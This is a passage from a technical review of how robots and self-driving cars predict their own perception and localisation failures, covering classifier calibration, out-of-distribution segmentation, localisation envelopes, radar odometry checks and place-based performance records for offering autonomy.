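That conclusion did not hold up. Grimmett and colleagues explain in their corrigendum that the software that converted the SVMs' scores into probabilities had badly chosen limits on its optimisation. The SVMs therefore never returned a probability between roughly 0.000001 and 0.0025. Some scores that should have produced probabilities in that range produced ones below 0.000001.

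The fault can make the stop-or-go rule choose wrongly. Suppose the SVM should have given a 0.2% chance of a pedestrian, and $L$ is 1,000. The car should go only if the chance is below 0.1%, so it should stop. With the fault, the probability might come out below 0.0001%, and the car would drive on. If the pedestrian is there, driving on has a cost of 1,000, while stopping would have had none. The fault could change decisions only when $L$ was above about 400, but most of the tested range lay above that.

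They removed the fault and reran each test ten times. On the traffic lights, the linear SVM improved, but its decisions still incurred higher penalties than those of every other classifier except LogitBoost. On the pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones. On the cars, the linear SVM did as badly as before, and the linear Gaussian process also made catastrophic decisions in the extra runs. That fits the weakness of the linear kernel, whose confidence can level off too high.

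According to the corrigendum, only the random forest, among the real classifiers in the study, avoided catastrophic errors on all three datasets, and it did so only by being uncertain about every decision. The Gaussian processes were "slightly more introspective" than the SVMs, but the differences did not seem to matter for the decisions in practice. Grimmett and colleagues also noted that they had not controlled factors such as the choice of kernel and the way they trained the calibration.

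The road-sign test, which the fault did not affect, still stands, as does the argument for wanting introspection. To illustrate that argument, the corrigendum adds two imaginary classifiers, each wrong 25% of the time. One is equally likely to be wrong at any level of confidence, and the other makes all its mistakes near 50% confidence. Under the stop-or-go rule, the second never does worse than the first, whatever the value of $L$, and usually does better. So enough introspection would help a car. The real classifiers mostly fell between the two.

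The correction also weakens the 2016 paper's claim that introspection belongs to a type of classifier rather than to any particular one. A few badly chosen limits in a calibration routine changed how dangerous the SVMs looked. Implementation may also have affected the Gaussian process results. The sparse version often did better than the full one despite using less data, which the paper attributes to the two coming from different software libraries.

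### Neural networks and the same problem

Neural networks, which Grimmett and colleagues left for later work, soon replaced all seven of their classifiers in robot vision. An ordinary network has one set of trained weights, so in their terms it has a single boundary. It usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Networks trained this way tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar images.

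The natural remedy is again to average over many models. An ensemble does this by training several networks separately and comparing their answers. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times, with a random part of it switched off each time. Rudolph Triebel, who co-wrote the 2013 and 2016 papers, worked on a third method at the German Aerospace Center. In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020) took an already trained network and treated each weight as uncertain. The size of the uncertainty depends on how sharply the network's error rises when the weight changes. They then drew 30 sets of weights and averaged the answers.

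On a standard set of small photographs, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 4.57% to 0.18%, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. The improvement looks slightly overstated, since the researchers seem to have measured it on the same pictures they used to tune the method. The test also used pictures of familiar kinds, so it measured calibration and gives little evidence of how a network that knows only stop signs would respond to a yield sign. Feng, Durner and colleagues (2021) continued the work at the same centre in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, with two applications on robots.

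Running a network 30 times on each image is slow for a moving car, so the Oxford group looked for a way to get a useful measure of uncertainty from a single run.

### Teaching a network what does not belong

By 2021 the group was working on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, vegetation and so on. *Fool Me Once* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2021) shows an ordinary segmentation network labelling a pedestrian's shirt as sky with high confidence. The pedestrian was closer to the camera than any in the training images.

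Williams and colleagues added out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. Their network flags individual pixels, since a strange object usually stands in an otherwise ordinary street. Training it requires examples of things other than roads, cars and pedestrians. The researchers took these from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and pasted pieces of the photographs into driving scenes and pieces of driving scenes into the photographs.

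A network could learn to detect signs of pasting instead of unfamiliar content, so the researchers blurred the edges of each piece, matched its colour to the surroundings and also pasted pieces between images from the same collection. Some ImageNet pieces showed familiar things, such as cars and people, so training ignored the 20% of ImageNet features that most resembled the driving ones. The training objective pulled the features of familiar pixels together and pushed the rest away, in an attempt to create the distance that Grimmett and colleagues had hoped to find.

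Williams and colleagues first tested the network on driving scenes into which they had pasted foreign objects. It picked out the objects with an overlap of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect outline. An ordinary network that used its softmax confidence to detect them scored 0.16. The second, harder test used 1,000 real photographs of unusual road scenes from a collection called WildDash. When each network could reject the 40% of pixels it was least sure of, their network labelled the remaining 60% better than the others did, by about 0.2 on the same overlap scale. The other methods reached that quality only after rejecting 70% to 80% of the pixels.

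Several of the other methods beat the ordinary network on pasted objects but did no better than it on the real photographs, so success with pasted objects is poor evidence that a method will work on a road. The comparison is also a little unfair to the ordinary network, because Williams and colleagues chose the 1,000 photographs on which it had done worst.

### Learning doubt from unlabelled driving

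Pasted photographs only crudely represent what a car will meet. In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) instead used ordinary, unlabelled recordings of the place where the car will drive. These are easy to collect because somebody only has to drive there with a camera.

The network turns each pixel into a list of numbers. For each class, the program averages the lists of the training pixels labelled with that class to get a typical example, called a prototype. It gives a new pixel the class of the most similar prototype, or marks the pixel as uncertain if that similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$.

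Unlabelled images don't show which pixels the network gets wrong, so Williams and colleagues used agreement to teach it where to be uncertain. The program makes two copies of each unlabelled image, with different crops and colours, and labels both. If a pixel gets the same class in both copies, the label is probably right. The program sets $\gamma$ so that the share of pixels it marks as certain equals the share on which the copies agree. It then trains the network to give the same class in both copies more often, using only the certain pixels.

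They used labelled images from Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes, and tested the method on more than 700 images they had labelled for the purpose from London, the New Forest and the Scottish Highlands. An ordinary network trained on Cityscapes labelled 57% of the pixels correctly in London, 54% in the New Forest and 39% in Scotland. The table shows how well each method's confidence separated correctly labelled pixels from wrongly labelled ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct pixel gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

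| Method | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (eight runs) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Distance from the training data (Mukhoti and colleagues' method) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Williams and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The same, trained on London first | – | 0.88 | 0.86 |

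The method in the fourth row is the closest to Grimmett and colleagues' hypothesis, since it measures uncertainty as distance from the training data in the network's own features. It was hardly better than guessing. Yet Williams and colleagues' method also uses distance, measured to the prototypes. The difference lies mainly in the features. Distance indicates error only if training has placed unfamiliar things far away, and training only on labelled city streets does nothing to ensure that.

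The gap narrowed when the researchers replaced Cityscapes with Berkeley DeepDrive, a larger and more varied set of labelled data. An ensemble of ten networks then scored 0.87 in Scotland, compared with 0.86 for their own method. Their network was still much faster, processing 183 images a second on a graphics processor, while the ensemble processed 17 at best.

A threshold $\gamma$ that the program had set for one region also worked almost perfectly in the other two. On the WildDash photographs, which resembled neither the labelled nor the unlabelled training data, the version trained on Scotland scored 0.85, and the best of the other methods scored 0.80.

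In one example, a horse stands on the road. The network has no class for horses and mislabels it, but marks the label as uncertain. In Scotland, it labelled a pile of timber as a vehicle and marked that as uncertain too. These cases are encouraging, but agreement between two copies of an image is an imperfect guide. If the network labels a horse as a bush in both copies, the program treats the label as probably right and trains the network to be more confident in it.

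Even the good scores leave a lot of error. At the threshold that gave the best balance in Scotland, the classifier was right and certain about 43% of pixels, and wrong but uncertain about another 35%. For the remaining 22%, it was either wrong and certain, which is dangerous, or right and uncertain, which makes the car needlessly cautious. Whether a car could drive safely with these results depends on the whole vehicle, not only its camera.

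Williams and colleagues' failed experiments show how badly a single score can mislead. In one variant, the network's features had collapsed, so nearly everything looked like road. On the Scottish images, this variant put 90% of pixels in a "safe" state, either right and certain or wrong and flagged as uncertain. This was the highest figure of any version, because the variant flagged every pixel and was wrong about nearly all of them. The researchers struck out such results and reported, beside each score, how many pixels were both right and certain. Grimmett and colleagues' random forest raised a milder form of the same problem.

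In a follow-up the same year, *Masked γ-SSL*, Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2024) started from a general-purpose vision model that others had trained on a very large number of images, and hid parts of each image during their own training. They found this method simpler and less sensitive to how they altered the copies, and it again beat the competing methods on the same three regions.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

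Researchers often treat "uncertain" and "out of distribution" as the same thing. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this confusion is built into the most popular detection methods. Some methods flag an input when the classifier is uncertain, but a familiar input can also be ambiguous. Others flag an input when its features are far from the training data, but a new kind of object can have features close to those of a familiar one. In their view, larger models, more data, ensembles and training on examples of unusual inputs do not remove these errors.

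For a car, the two mistakes are not equally serious. A distant shape that might be a person or a post is familiar but ambiguous, and a car loses very little by slowing down for it. Mistaking a mattress on the road for a patch of tarmac is dangerous, and the 70 km/h sign was a harmless example of the same mistake. Li and colleagues' criticism applies fully to novelty detectors, but less to the Oxford work, which from 2013 onwards aimed to predict mistakes whatever their cause. Novelty was never a reliable sign of error anyway, since FAB-MAP, the group's place recogniser, had worked on indoor footage quite unlike its training images. But even when the goal is to predict errors, a network still gives no warning when an unfamiliar object has familiar features.

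### Strange objects on the road, 2025 and 2026

Most recent work has concentrated on unexpected objects lying in the road. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews the methods that use camera images. Laser scanning had received much less attention until Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, released what they believe is the first public set of laser recordings with every point on such objects labelled. They came across some of the objects in traffic and put others on the road themselves, including buckets, chairs and surfboards.

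The two standard ways of averaging over models, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, did badly at detecting strange objects in the lidar tests reported in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). An ensemble had a 0.91 chance of ranking a point on a strange object above an ordinary point, which sounds as good as anything in the Oxford table. But to catch 95% of the points on strange objects, it would also have to flag 37% of the ordinary ones. Its average precision, which takes into account how rare the strange points are, was only 6.94%, and Monte Carlo dropout's was 0.17%.

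A method can look excellent on one measure and hopeless on another because strange objects are rare. Suppose that one point in 1,000 belongs to a strange object. A detector that catches 95% of those points and also flags 37% of the others raises about 390 false alarms for every true one, and a car can't brake for all of them. The score that Williams and colleagues used also doesn't account for rarity, but wrong pixels were common in their tests, so it was much less misleading.

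Newer methods use additional information instead of relying on the network's own confidence. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that links images to text, and *LARAD* (2026) uses reasoning about the scene's layout. *ReinSeg* (2026) combines several kinds of sensor data. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains on artificial strange objects, as the Oxford group did with its pasted photographs.

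All of these methods judge only what is in front of the car at that moment, though the same car may have driven the street a hundred times. The group used those earlier drives to keep performance records of how often a detector had been right at each place.

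## Predicting where the robot will lose its position

Localisers, like detectors, work better in some places than in others. A robot following a recorded route may stray several metres from it in an open space and still find its position, yet get lost less than a metre from the route beside a wall. In *Know Your Limits* (2015), Churchill, Tong and colleagues used the term "localisation envelope" for the area around a recorded route in which the robot can still localise, and built a model to predict its shape.

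The work used teach and repeat, in which a person drives a route once to record it and the robot then follows the recording by itself. The recording is a chain of stored stereo images (keyframes) with their landmarks, much like a single experience in a plastic map. If a parked van blocks the route, the robot needs to predict whether it can drive round the van without losing its position. A lost robot has to backtrack, if it can, to a place it recognises.

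Paul Furgale and Timothy Barfoot had measured the envelope in their teach-and-repeat system by manually placing the camera further and further from the path until matching failed. They did this at several points and averaged the results into one width for the whole route, which is bound to be too wide beside a wall and too narrow in the open.

Most of the variation comes from how far away the landmarks are. If the robot moves 1 m sideways without turning, a landmark 20 m straight ahead shifts by about 3 degrees in its view, and one 2 m ahead shifts by about 27 degrees. Nearby objects also appear to change shape as the camera moves, or leave the image. The envelope can also be lopsided. Where the Oxford route had a fence on one side and open ground on the other, the robot could stray much further towards the open side.

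### A model of the envelope

Grimmett and colleagues used Gaussian processes to choose between classes. Churchill and colleagues used one to predict a number $y$, the share of a keyframe's landmarks that the localiser will match. The model has three inputs: the sideways offset from the path $s$ (positive on one side, negative on the other), the distance along the path $d$, and the curvature of the path at that point $c$. A covariance function sets how alike the scores at two points should be:

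$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{3}\,\tau\bigr)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,\tau}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{(s-s')^2}{\ell_s^2}+\frac{(d-d')^2}{\ell_d^2}+\frac{(c-c')^2}{\ell_c^2}}$$

The three length scales $\ell$ set how quickly the similarity fades in each direction, and $\sigma_f^2$ sets the overall size. The program picks the values that make the training data most probable. (The 2015 paper prints the exponential without its minus sign. This must be a misprint, because distant points would then be more alike than near ones.)

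For a new point $x_*$, the model returns a best estimate and a variance:

$$\bar y_* = k_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad V_* = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the scores at the training points, $K$ holds the covariance between every pair of training points, and $k_*$ holds the covariance between the new point and each training point. The program adds a noise term $\sigma_n^2$ wherever it compares a point with itself.

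With a single observation, a score of 0.8 on the path, and no noise, the predictions would be:

| Distance from the observation | Predicted score | Variance, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Half a length scale | 0.63 | 38% |
| One length scale | 0.39 | 77% |
| Two length scales | 0.11 | 98% |

The score falls towards zero because Churchill and colleagues assumed that the robot cannot localise anywhere until there is evidence that it can. A low prediction can therefore mean that the robot got lost there or that it has never been there. The variance is small in the first case and large in the second, so a planner could avoid the places where the robot got lost and cautiously explore the unknown ones.

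To gather training data, the robot repeats the route and at intervals moves sideways off it until the localiser fails. It then returns using visual odometry, which is accurate enough over a few metres. Ordinary repeat drives also provide data, though mostly from close to the path.

### The test in central Oxford

Churchill and colleagues recorded a 110 m route in central Oxford, then made one sampling run with detours every metre or two on the straights and at the start, middle and end of each corner. They tested the model on six further runs totalling 6,329 stereo images. On some runs they stayed close to the path, and on the most divergent they strayed far from it to try to get lost. They counted a predicted score above 0.4 as a prediction that the robot would localise.

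The model had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 99.3%, for an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 97.4%. On the third run, its worst, F1 was 90.5%.

In these figures, a positive is a predicted success. Churchill and colleagues do not state this outright, but it follows from their account of the third run, when the robot cut two of the three main corners and the localiser failed at points that the model had placed inside the envelope. Precision fell to 85.6% while recall stayed at 96.0%. If a positive were a predicted failure, these unpredicted failures would have lowered recall instead. The overall precision therefore means that the localiser failed on 4.5% of the images where the model had predicted success.

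The share of failures that the model predicts matters most for a robot. Churchill and colleagues report precision and recall, but not how often the localiser worked during the six runs, which is also needed to calculate this share. The table gives the share for three possible success rates. The last column gives the F1 score of a useless model that always predicts success.

| Images on which the localiser worked | Failures the model would have predicted | F1 of always predicting success |
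|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 58% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 81% | 88.9% |

Since at least one run was meant to get the robot lost, the true share was probably well below 95%, and the model probably did predict most failures, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this. Churchill and colleagues also used the localiser's own result as the ground truth, because GPS was unreliable among the buildings. If the localiser returned a wrong position without failing, that would have counted as a success.

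The corner-cutting run also showed a limitation of the model, which assumes that the robot always faces along the path. Churchill and colleagues left out heading to keep the model simple, and because even a modest turn changes the view so much that the envelope for rotation is small. But a wheeled robot has to turn to move sideways, by at least 11 degrees to shift 1 m within 5 m of driving. The assumption is therefore wrong during a detour round an obstacle, when the robot most needs the prediction.

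### Predicting the envelope of a new route

The 2015 model works only on the route where the robot collected its samples, because distance along the path is one of its inputs. In *Off the Beaten Track* (2016), Dequaire, Tong and colleagues replaced that input with a bag-of-words description of the nearest keyframe, in the form FAB-MAP uses, with 1,310 visual words. If a new stretch of path looks like one where the robot has already measured its envelope, the new model predicts a similar envelope there.

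Dequaire and colleagues tested this in University Parks in Oxford with a Husky, a small wheeled robot. They taught it two routes, A (about 100 m) and B (about 70 m), and repeated each seven times at fixed offsets of up to 1 m on either side. Some places gave as few as 5 matched landmarks and others more than 80. This model predicts the number of matches rather than the share, and they counted 25 matches as a success.

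| Model | Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | some repeats of A | other repeats of A | 0.939 |
| Appearance | some repeats of A | other repeats of A | 0.949 |
| Appearance | A | B | 0.915 |
| Appearance | B | A | 0.799 |

On a familiar route, appearance works as well as position for prediction. Dequaire and colleagues give two likely causes for the drop to 0.799. Route B provided less data, and the weather changed more while they recorded it, so the robot got lost several times and the model may have learned to make pessimistic predictions. Both routes also lie in the same park, so the results show only that the model transfers from one stretch of grass and trees to another, which is a much easier test than transferring from a park to a city street.

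### When the light changes after teaching

On one part of route B, the keyframe had 102 landmarks spread widely across the image, and the model trained on route A predicted good localisation. By the time the robot repeated the route, shadows had appeared and the grass had changed colour. The localiser matched few landmarks, and it failed on at least two of the repeats.

On part of route A, the model trained on route B underestimated how well the robot would localise. It predicted poor localisation because the keyframe was dull and had only 42 landmarks. But most of those landmarks lay on the skyline, the light hardly changed, and nearly all the landmarks matched.

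The model could not have predicted either result, because the image from the teaching drive contains no information about later lighting. If the same scene gives a high score on one day and a low one on another, the model treats the difference as measurement noise. It has only one noise term for all scenes, so it uses the same noise level for a lawn under trees, where shadows come and go, as for a stone wall.

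The predicted variance doesn't give a warning either. Once the program has chosen the length scales, $V_*$ depends only on how close the new point is to the training points, not on their scores. A scene full of landmarks that resembles good scenes from the training route therefore gets a high score and a fairly low variance, even if its appearance is about to change. Grimmett and colleagues wanted to avoid such confident wrong answers, but this one comes from the kind of model they had recommended.

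The choice of score also affects these cases. To reach 25 matches, the localiser has to match a quarter of the 102 landmarks in the rich scene but 60% of the 42 in the dull one. Under the 2015 rule, which requires 40% of landmarks to match, it would need 41 matches in the rich scene and 17 in the dull one. Dequaire and colleagues concluded that the quality of landmarks seems to matter more than their number.

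They suggested learning separate models for different times and weather, in the spirit of experience-based navigation. The robot would then have to work out which model fits the current conditions. Path memory, which ranks experiences based on which ones have matched recently, is one way to do this, though they did not try it.

### Checking the odometry

A robot outside its envelope has only odometry to bring it back, so it needs to know when the odometry is wrong. Aldera, De Martini and colleagues worked on this problem for radar in *What Could Go Wrong?* (2019), where their odometry estimated how far the vehicle had moved by comparing successive scans, a quarter of a second apart. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Introspective Radar Odometry* describes two situations in which it failed. Between tall parallel hedges, the scan showed two lines that looked the same however far the vehicle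 had driven. On rough ground in Iceland, the vehicle pitched upwards and nearly everything ahead of it disappeared from the next scan.

The program matches points between scans by comparing their distances to other points. Two candidate matches agree if their points are the same distance apart in both scans. The program fills a table with an entry for every pair of candidate matches, and the entry is large if the pair agrees. It then computes the table's principal eigenvector, which gives each match a score that is high if the match agrees with many other high-scoring matches. If three matches agree with each other and a fourth agrees with none, the scores are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.

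The pattern of these numbers differs clearly between good and bad motion estimates. According to *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), Aldera and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two apart, using satellite positioning and inertial sensors to label the training examples. When the classifier predicts a bad estimate, the program uses a filter that extrapolates from the vehicle's recent motion until scan matching recovers.

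On a 15.81 km drive through country and town, which the group chose because radar odometry struggled there, this cut the number of odometry failures by 24.7%. In *What Goes Around*, Aldera, Gadd and colleagues (2022) removed some errors at their source by using the fact that a car moves along smooth arcs. Each match implies an arc, and they discarded the matches whose arcs disagreed most with the rest. This reduced the typical error in distance from 4.68% to 2.53%.

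The group applied a similar check to radar place recognition. Yuan, Newman and Gadd (2023), in *Off the Radar*, trained a network that gives each scan a description and a variance. A robot can then avoid estimating its position from a high-variance scan. When two visits scan the same spot, the program keeps the scan with the lower variance, so the map doesn't grow. A plastic map keeps both scans, but this matters more for cameras than for radar because radar images change less with the weather. The variance covers only noise in the data, such as speckle and temporary obstructions, and isn't designed to flag a place unlike any in the training set.

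More recently, some of the group have used "introspection" to mean explaining a localiser's answers afterwards. Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025), in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, trained a network to recognise places in a simulated office from the types of object nearby. They removed one type at a time and measured the loss in performance, adjusted for how common the type was. Removing bins and couches reduced performance most. They had expected the network to give less weight to bins, which people move around. An engineer could predict from this result that the localiser will perform worse when someone rearranges the office.

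### Predictions and checks since 2025

*Improving Visual Place Recognition with Sequence-Matching Receptiveness Prediction* (2025) distinguishes predictions of an outcome from checks that find an error after it happens. The envelope is a prediction and the radar classifier is a check. *Going Places* (2025), a review of place recognition, poses a choice between a system that is right 99.9% of the time but never notices its mistakes and one that is right 99% of the time and detects 99% of its mistakes. On 10,000 images, the first system makes 10 errors and detects none, while the second makes 100 and detects all but one. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which could make the second system unusable.

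Predictions have advanced most in planning. In *ActLoc*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict whether a camera will localise at any point in a mapped building, for 108 combinations of left-right and up-down angles. The Oxford models left out this rotation. When Li and colleagues used the network to turn the camera along planned paths in five simulated buildings, they localised between 24% and 53% of images to within 5 m and 10 degrees, compared with 11% to 40% for a camera that always faced forward. They had thinned out the maps to make the test more realistic. The network was trained using a localiser with one type of image feature, and it did no better than an earlier method when the localiser used another type. The method also needs a camera that can turn independently of the robot, which most cars lack.

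*Optimal Path Planning with Localization constraints* (2026) describes a planner for robots without GPS. It picks the shortest route that keeps the robot's uncertainty about its position within a set limit, and it needs a known environment and a model of the sensors. The robot in *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) learns from its own experience instead. It turned away from large blank surfaces before its localiser failed, and spent less time lost than with a standard planner.

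Similar predictors exist for lidar. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of a position from one scan, before any matching and without a map. This makes the method quick to apply to a new place, but it cannot detect that a building has gone since the last visit. Dequaire and colleagues met a similar limit with light. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), an underground robot combines several signs that smoke or dust is degrading its lidar, and switches to radar when the lidar becomes unreliable.

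### Failures with plenty of matches

Both Oxford models treat a high number of matches as a sign of success. In *Confidently Lost*, Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera (2026) found that this is wrong in the dark for MASt3R-SLAM, a system that builds its map while it localises. It uses a network that predicts the 3D shape of a scene from two images, and accepts a match when the two predictions agree to within 10 cm. The share of pixels that agreed was 0.936 for two images of pure noise and 0.935 for two real images taken in the dark.

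The program saves a new keyframe when the share of confident matches falls below 0.333, much as a plastic map saves a new experience when too few localisers succeed. On one dark recording of 1,605 images, the typical share stayed above 0.85. The program saved 7 keyframes and reported no error, although more than 95% of the matches it accepted were wrong. An envelope model trained on the program's match counts would probably have rated the darkest places among the best.

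Rajule and colleagues used unusually high agreement to detect the fault. With a threshold of 0.65, their detector flagged 9 of 11 failed runs and none of 55 working ones. However, they chose the threshold using those same runs, and a legged robot with a different camera scored 0.72 on a healthy walk, which would have triggered a false alarm. The alarm can also come late, because the detector needs a second keyframe and the fault stops the program from saving keyframes. On three failed runs, the first reading came between 5.6 and 10.5 seconds after the start.

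A more elaborate monitor may do no better. *Noctif3R* (2026) describes a monitor built to predict unreported failures in systems like this. In the darkest conditions, it did exactly as well as guessing. A simple measure of how much light reached the camera did better and took 1.7 milliseconds, while the monitor took 60 to 100 times as long.

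## Predicting detector failures and deciding when to hand over control

A pedestrian detector gives no warning when it misses somebody, but its errors cluster by place. The Oxford group had noticed that the same detector worked well on some stretches of road and failed repeatedly on others, and that one bike rack in Milton Keynes always triggered false pedestrian detections. Churchill and colleagues had already modelled, place by place, how far a robot could stray from its path and still localise. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) did something similar for detectors, keeping a running score called a performance record for each place on a route.

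The group wanted to use the score for "autonomy on offer", in which the car offers to drive where it predicts its perception will work and leaves the driving to a person elsewhere. The 2013 RobotCar had made such offers through an iPad on familiar stretches of road. With a performance record, the offer depends on how well the detector has done on that stretch before.

### A running score for each place

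When the detector correctly finds a person, the program stores a 1 for that place. It stores a 0 when the detector reports a person who isn't there (a false positive) or misses one who is (a false negative). The program estimates $\theta$, the detector's success rate at that place, from these observations.

A plain percentage would mislead when there are few observations, since one success out of one gives 100%. Gurău and colleagues used a Beta distribution instead, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1 that is highest over the likeliest ones. A place with no record starts with a flat curve, Beta(1, 1), which makes every success rate equally likely. After $k$ successes in $n$ observations the curve is

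$$p(\theta \mid k, n) = \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

so updating a record only means adding 1 to one of two counts. Three successes and one failure give Beta(4, 2), with an average of 0.67. Thirty successes and ten failures give Beta(31, 11), with an average of 0.74 and a much narrower curve.

The program also has to choose which past observations to use. One version, LOC, uses everything recorded within a set GPS distance, whatever the weather was. The other, APP, uses experience-based navigation to match the live image to stored drives and takes observations only from the matching images, so on a night drive it should rely mostly on earlier night drives. Gurău and colleagues reasoned that two images similar enough for localisation would also give similar detections. This is plausible for errors caused by a bike rack or by the dark images a camera takes as it enters a tunnel. It is less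 convincing for missed pedestrians, because localisation relies on landmarks in the street, and different people are there each time.

The record leaves out the times when the detector correctly reports that nobody is present, because there is no detection to score. A quiet lane can therefore stay at Beta(1, 1) after many faultless drives. The model also treats observations at a place as independent, so one person waiting at a crossing can appear in a dozen successive images and count as a dozen successes.

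### When the car should offer to drive

The decision follows the same expected-loss rule as Grimmett and colleagues' stop-or-go test, with offering and denying autonomy as the two actions. The program treats the detector as failing at a place if its success rate is at or below a threshold $\tau$. For three successes, one failure and a threshold of 0.6, the probability of that is

$$P(\theta \le 0.6) = \int_0^{0.6} 20\,\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 5(0.6)^4 - 4(0.6)^5 \approx 0.34$$

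The expected loss of offering is this probability times the loss from a wrong offer. The expected loss of denying is the remaining 0.66 times the loss from a needless refusal, which is 1 here.

| Cost of a wrong offer | Expected loss of offering | Expected loss of denying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | offer |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.66 | deny |

A place with no record has a 0.6 probability of being below the threshold, so the car declines to drive there. This decision depends on the threshold. If $\tau$ were 0.4, the flat curve would give a probability of 0.4, and at equal costs the car would offer to drive somewhere it had never been.

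The car needs little evidence to make an offer. After $k$ successes and no failures, the probability that the detector's success rate is below the threshold is $0.6^{k+1}$. One success is therefore enough at equal costs, two are enough when a wrong offer costs three times as much as a missed one, and thirteen are enough when it costs a thousand times as much. A higher cost makes the car demand more evidence that the detector beats the threshold, but not a better detector. A detector that is right 70% of the time will eventually qualify at any cost ratio, so requiring it to be right 99% of the time means raising $\tau$.

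### Eight drives in Milton Keynes

Gurău and colleagues tested the records on a route in Milton Keynes that the group drove eight times in six months, covering 60 km and collecting 70,000 images. They predicted detector performance on each drive from the records of the other seven, although a real car would have only the earlier ones. The two pedestrian detectors were an SVM retrained on its own errors in central Oxford and MS-CNN, a neural network that was among the best of its time.

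Labelling that many images by hand was impractical, so a laser detector supplied the reference answers. It found people in 3D scans, tracked them between scans, and projected them into the camera images. Lasers don't depend on daylight, so the reference shouldn't fail for the same reasons as the camera. The SVM scored similarly against the laser detections and the hand labels on a labelled set containing 3,627 pedestrians. The car needs the laser only while it builds the record.

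The reference was still imperfect. MS-CNN appeared to make errors on more images than the older SVM did, but Gurău and colleagues suspected that it was finding people whom the laser had missed. The record would then count those correct detections as errors. It would also omit anyone whom both the detector and the laser missed.

To score the decisions, they counted an image as a failure if it contained any false detection. Offering autonomy on such an image was a wrong offer, and denying it on any other image was a needless refusal. To compare the two versions fairly, they adjusted them to offer autonomy on the same share of the route. These are the results for the SVM.

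| Route offered | Wrong offers, LOC | Wrong offers, APP | Needless refusals, LOC | Needless refusals, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.0% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% | 17.3% |
| 70% | 33.1% | 29.4% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

APP did better in all six comparisons, so matching by appearance seems to help. The exact figures are harder to trust. If they are shares of all images, each pair of error rates implies what share of images contained a false detection. That share should be the same throughout, but it ranges from 49% to 61%. The figures are also inconsistent if they are shares of the offers and refusals.

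A second set of results, at a fixed threshold of 0.6, has figures that are consistent with each other and show more clearly how good the offers were. They imply that the SVM made a false detection on about 43% of images and MS-CNN on about 51%, so a car making offers at random would be wrong at those rates. The table shows how often the offers were wrong when the car used the records.

| Detector and version | Route offered, equal costs | Share of those offers that were wrong | Route offered, triple cost | Share of those offers that were wrong |
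|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, LOC | 6.6% | 21% | about 2% | 24% |
| SVM, APP | 41.3% | 30% | 24.1% | 26% |
| MS-CNN, LOC | 16.6% | 41% | 7.2% | 35% |
| MS-CNN, APP | 32.7% | 43% | 18.2% | 41% |

(For LOC with the SVM at triple cost, Gurău and colleagues print 6.57% again, which is probably a misprint, since their other figures imply about 2%.)

With the SVM, APP cut the share of wrong offers from 43% to 30%, and to 26% at triple cost. The reduction with MS-CNN was smaller, from 51% to 43%, and to 41% at triple cost. Gurău and colleagues thought the network might already cope with changes in appearance, leaving little for APP to add. The noisy reference may matter as much, because APP can't learn much from recorded errors that weren't real.

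They also conclude that both versions made fewer mistakes in total than a car that always drives or one that never does. At this threshold, that isn't true of LOC with the SVM, which offered to drive so rarely that it made the wrong decision on 53% of images, ten percentage points more than a car that always drives.

### The offer as a handover

A person has to take over when the car stops offering autonomy. Gurău and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Merat et al., which found that drivers can need up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 to steady the vehicle. At 30 mph, a car covers about 200 m in 15 seconds and about 540 m in 40. The decision to offer autonomy therefore has to be right for road the car hasn't reached yet.

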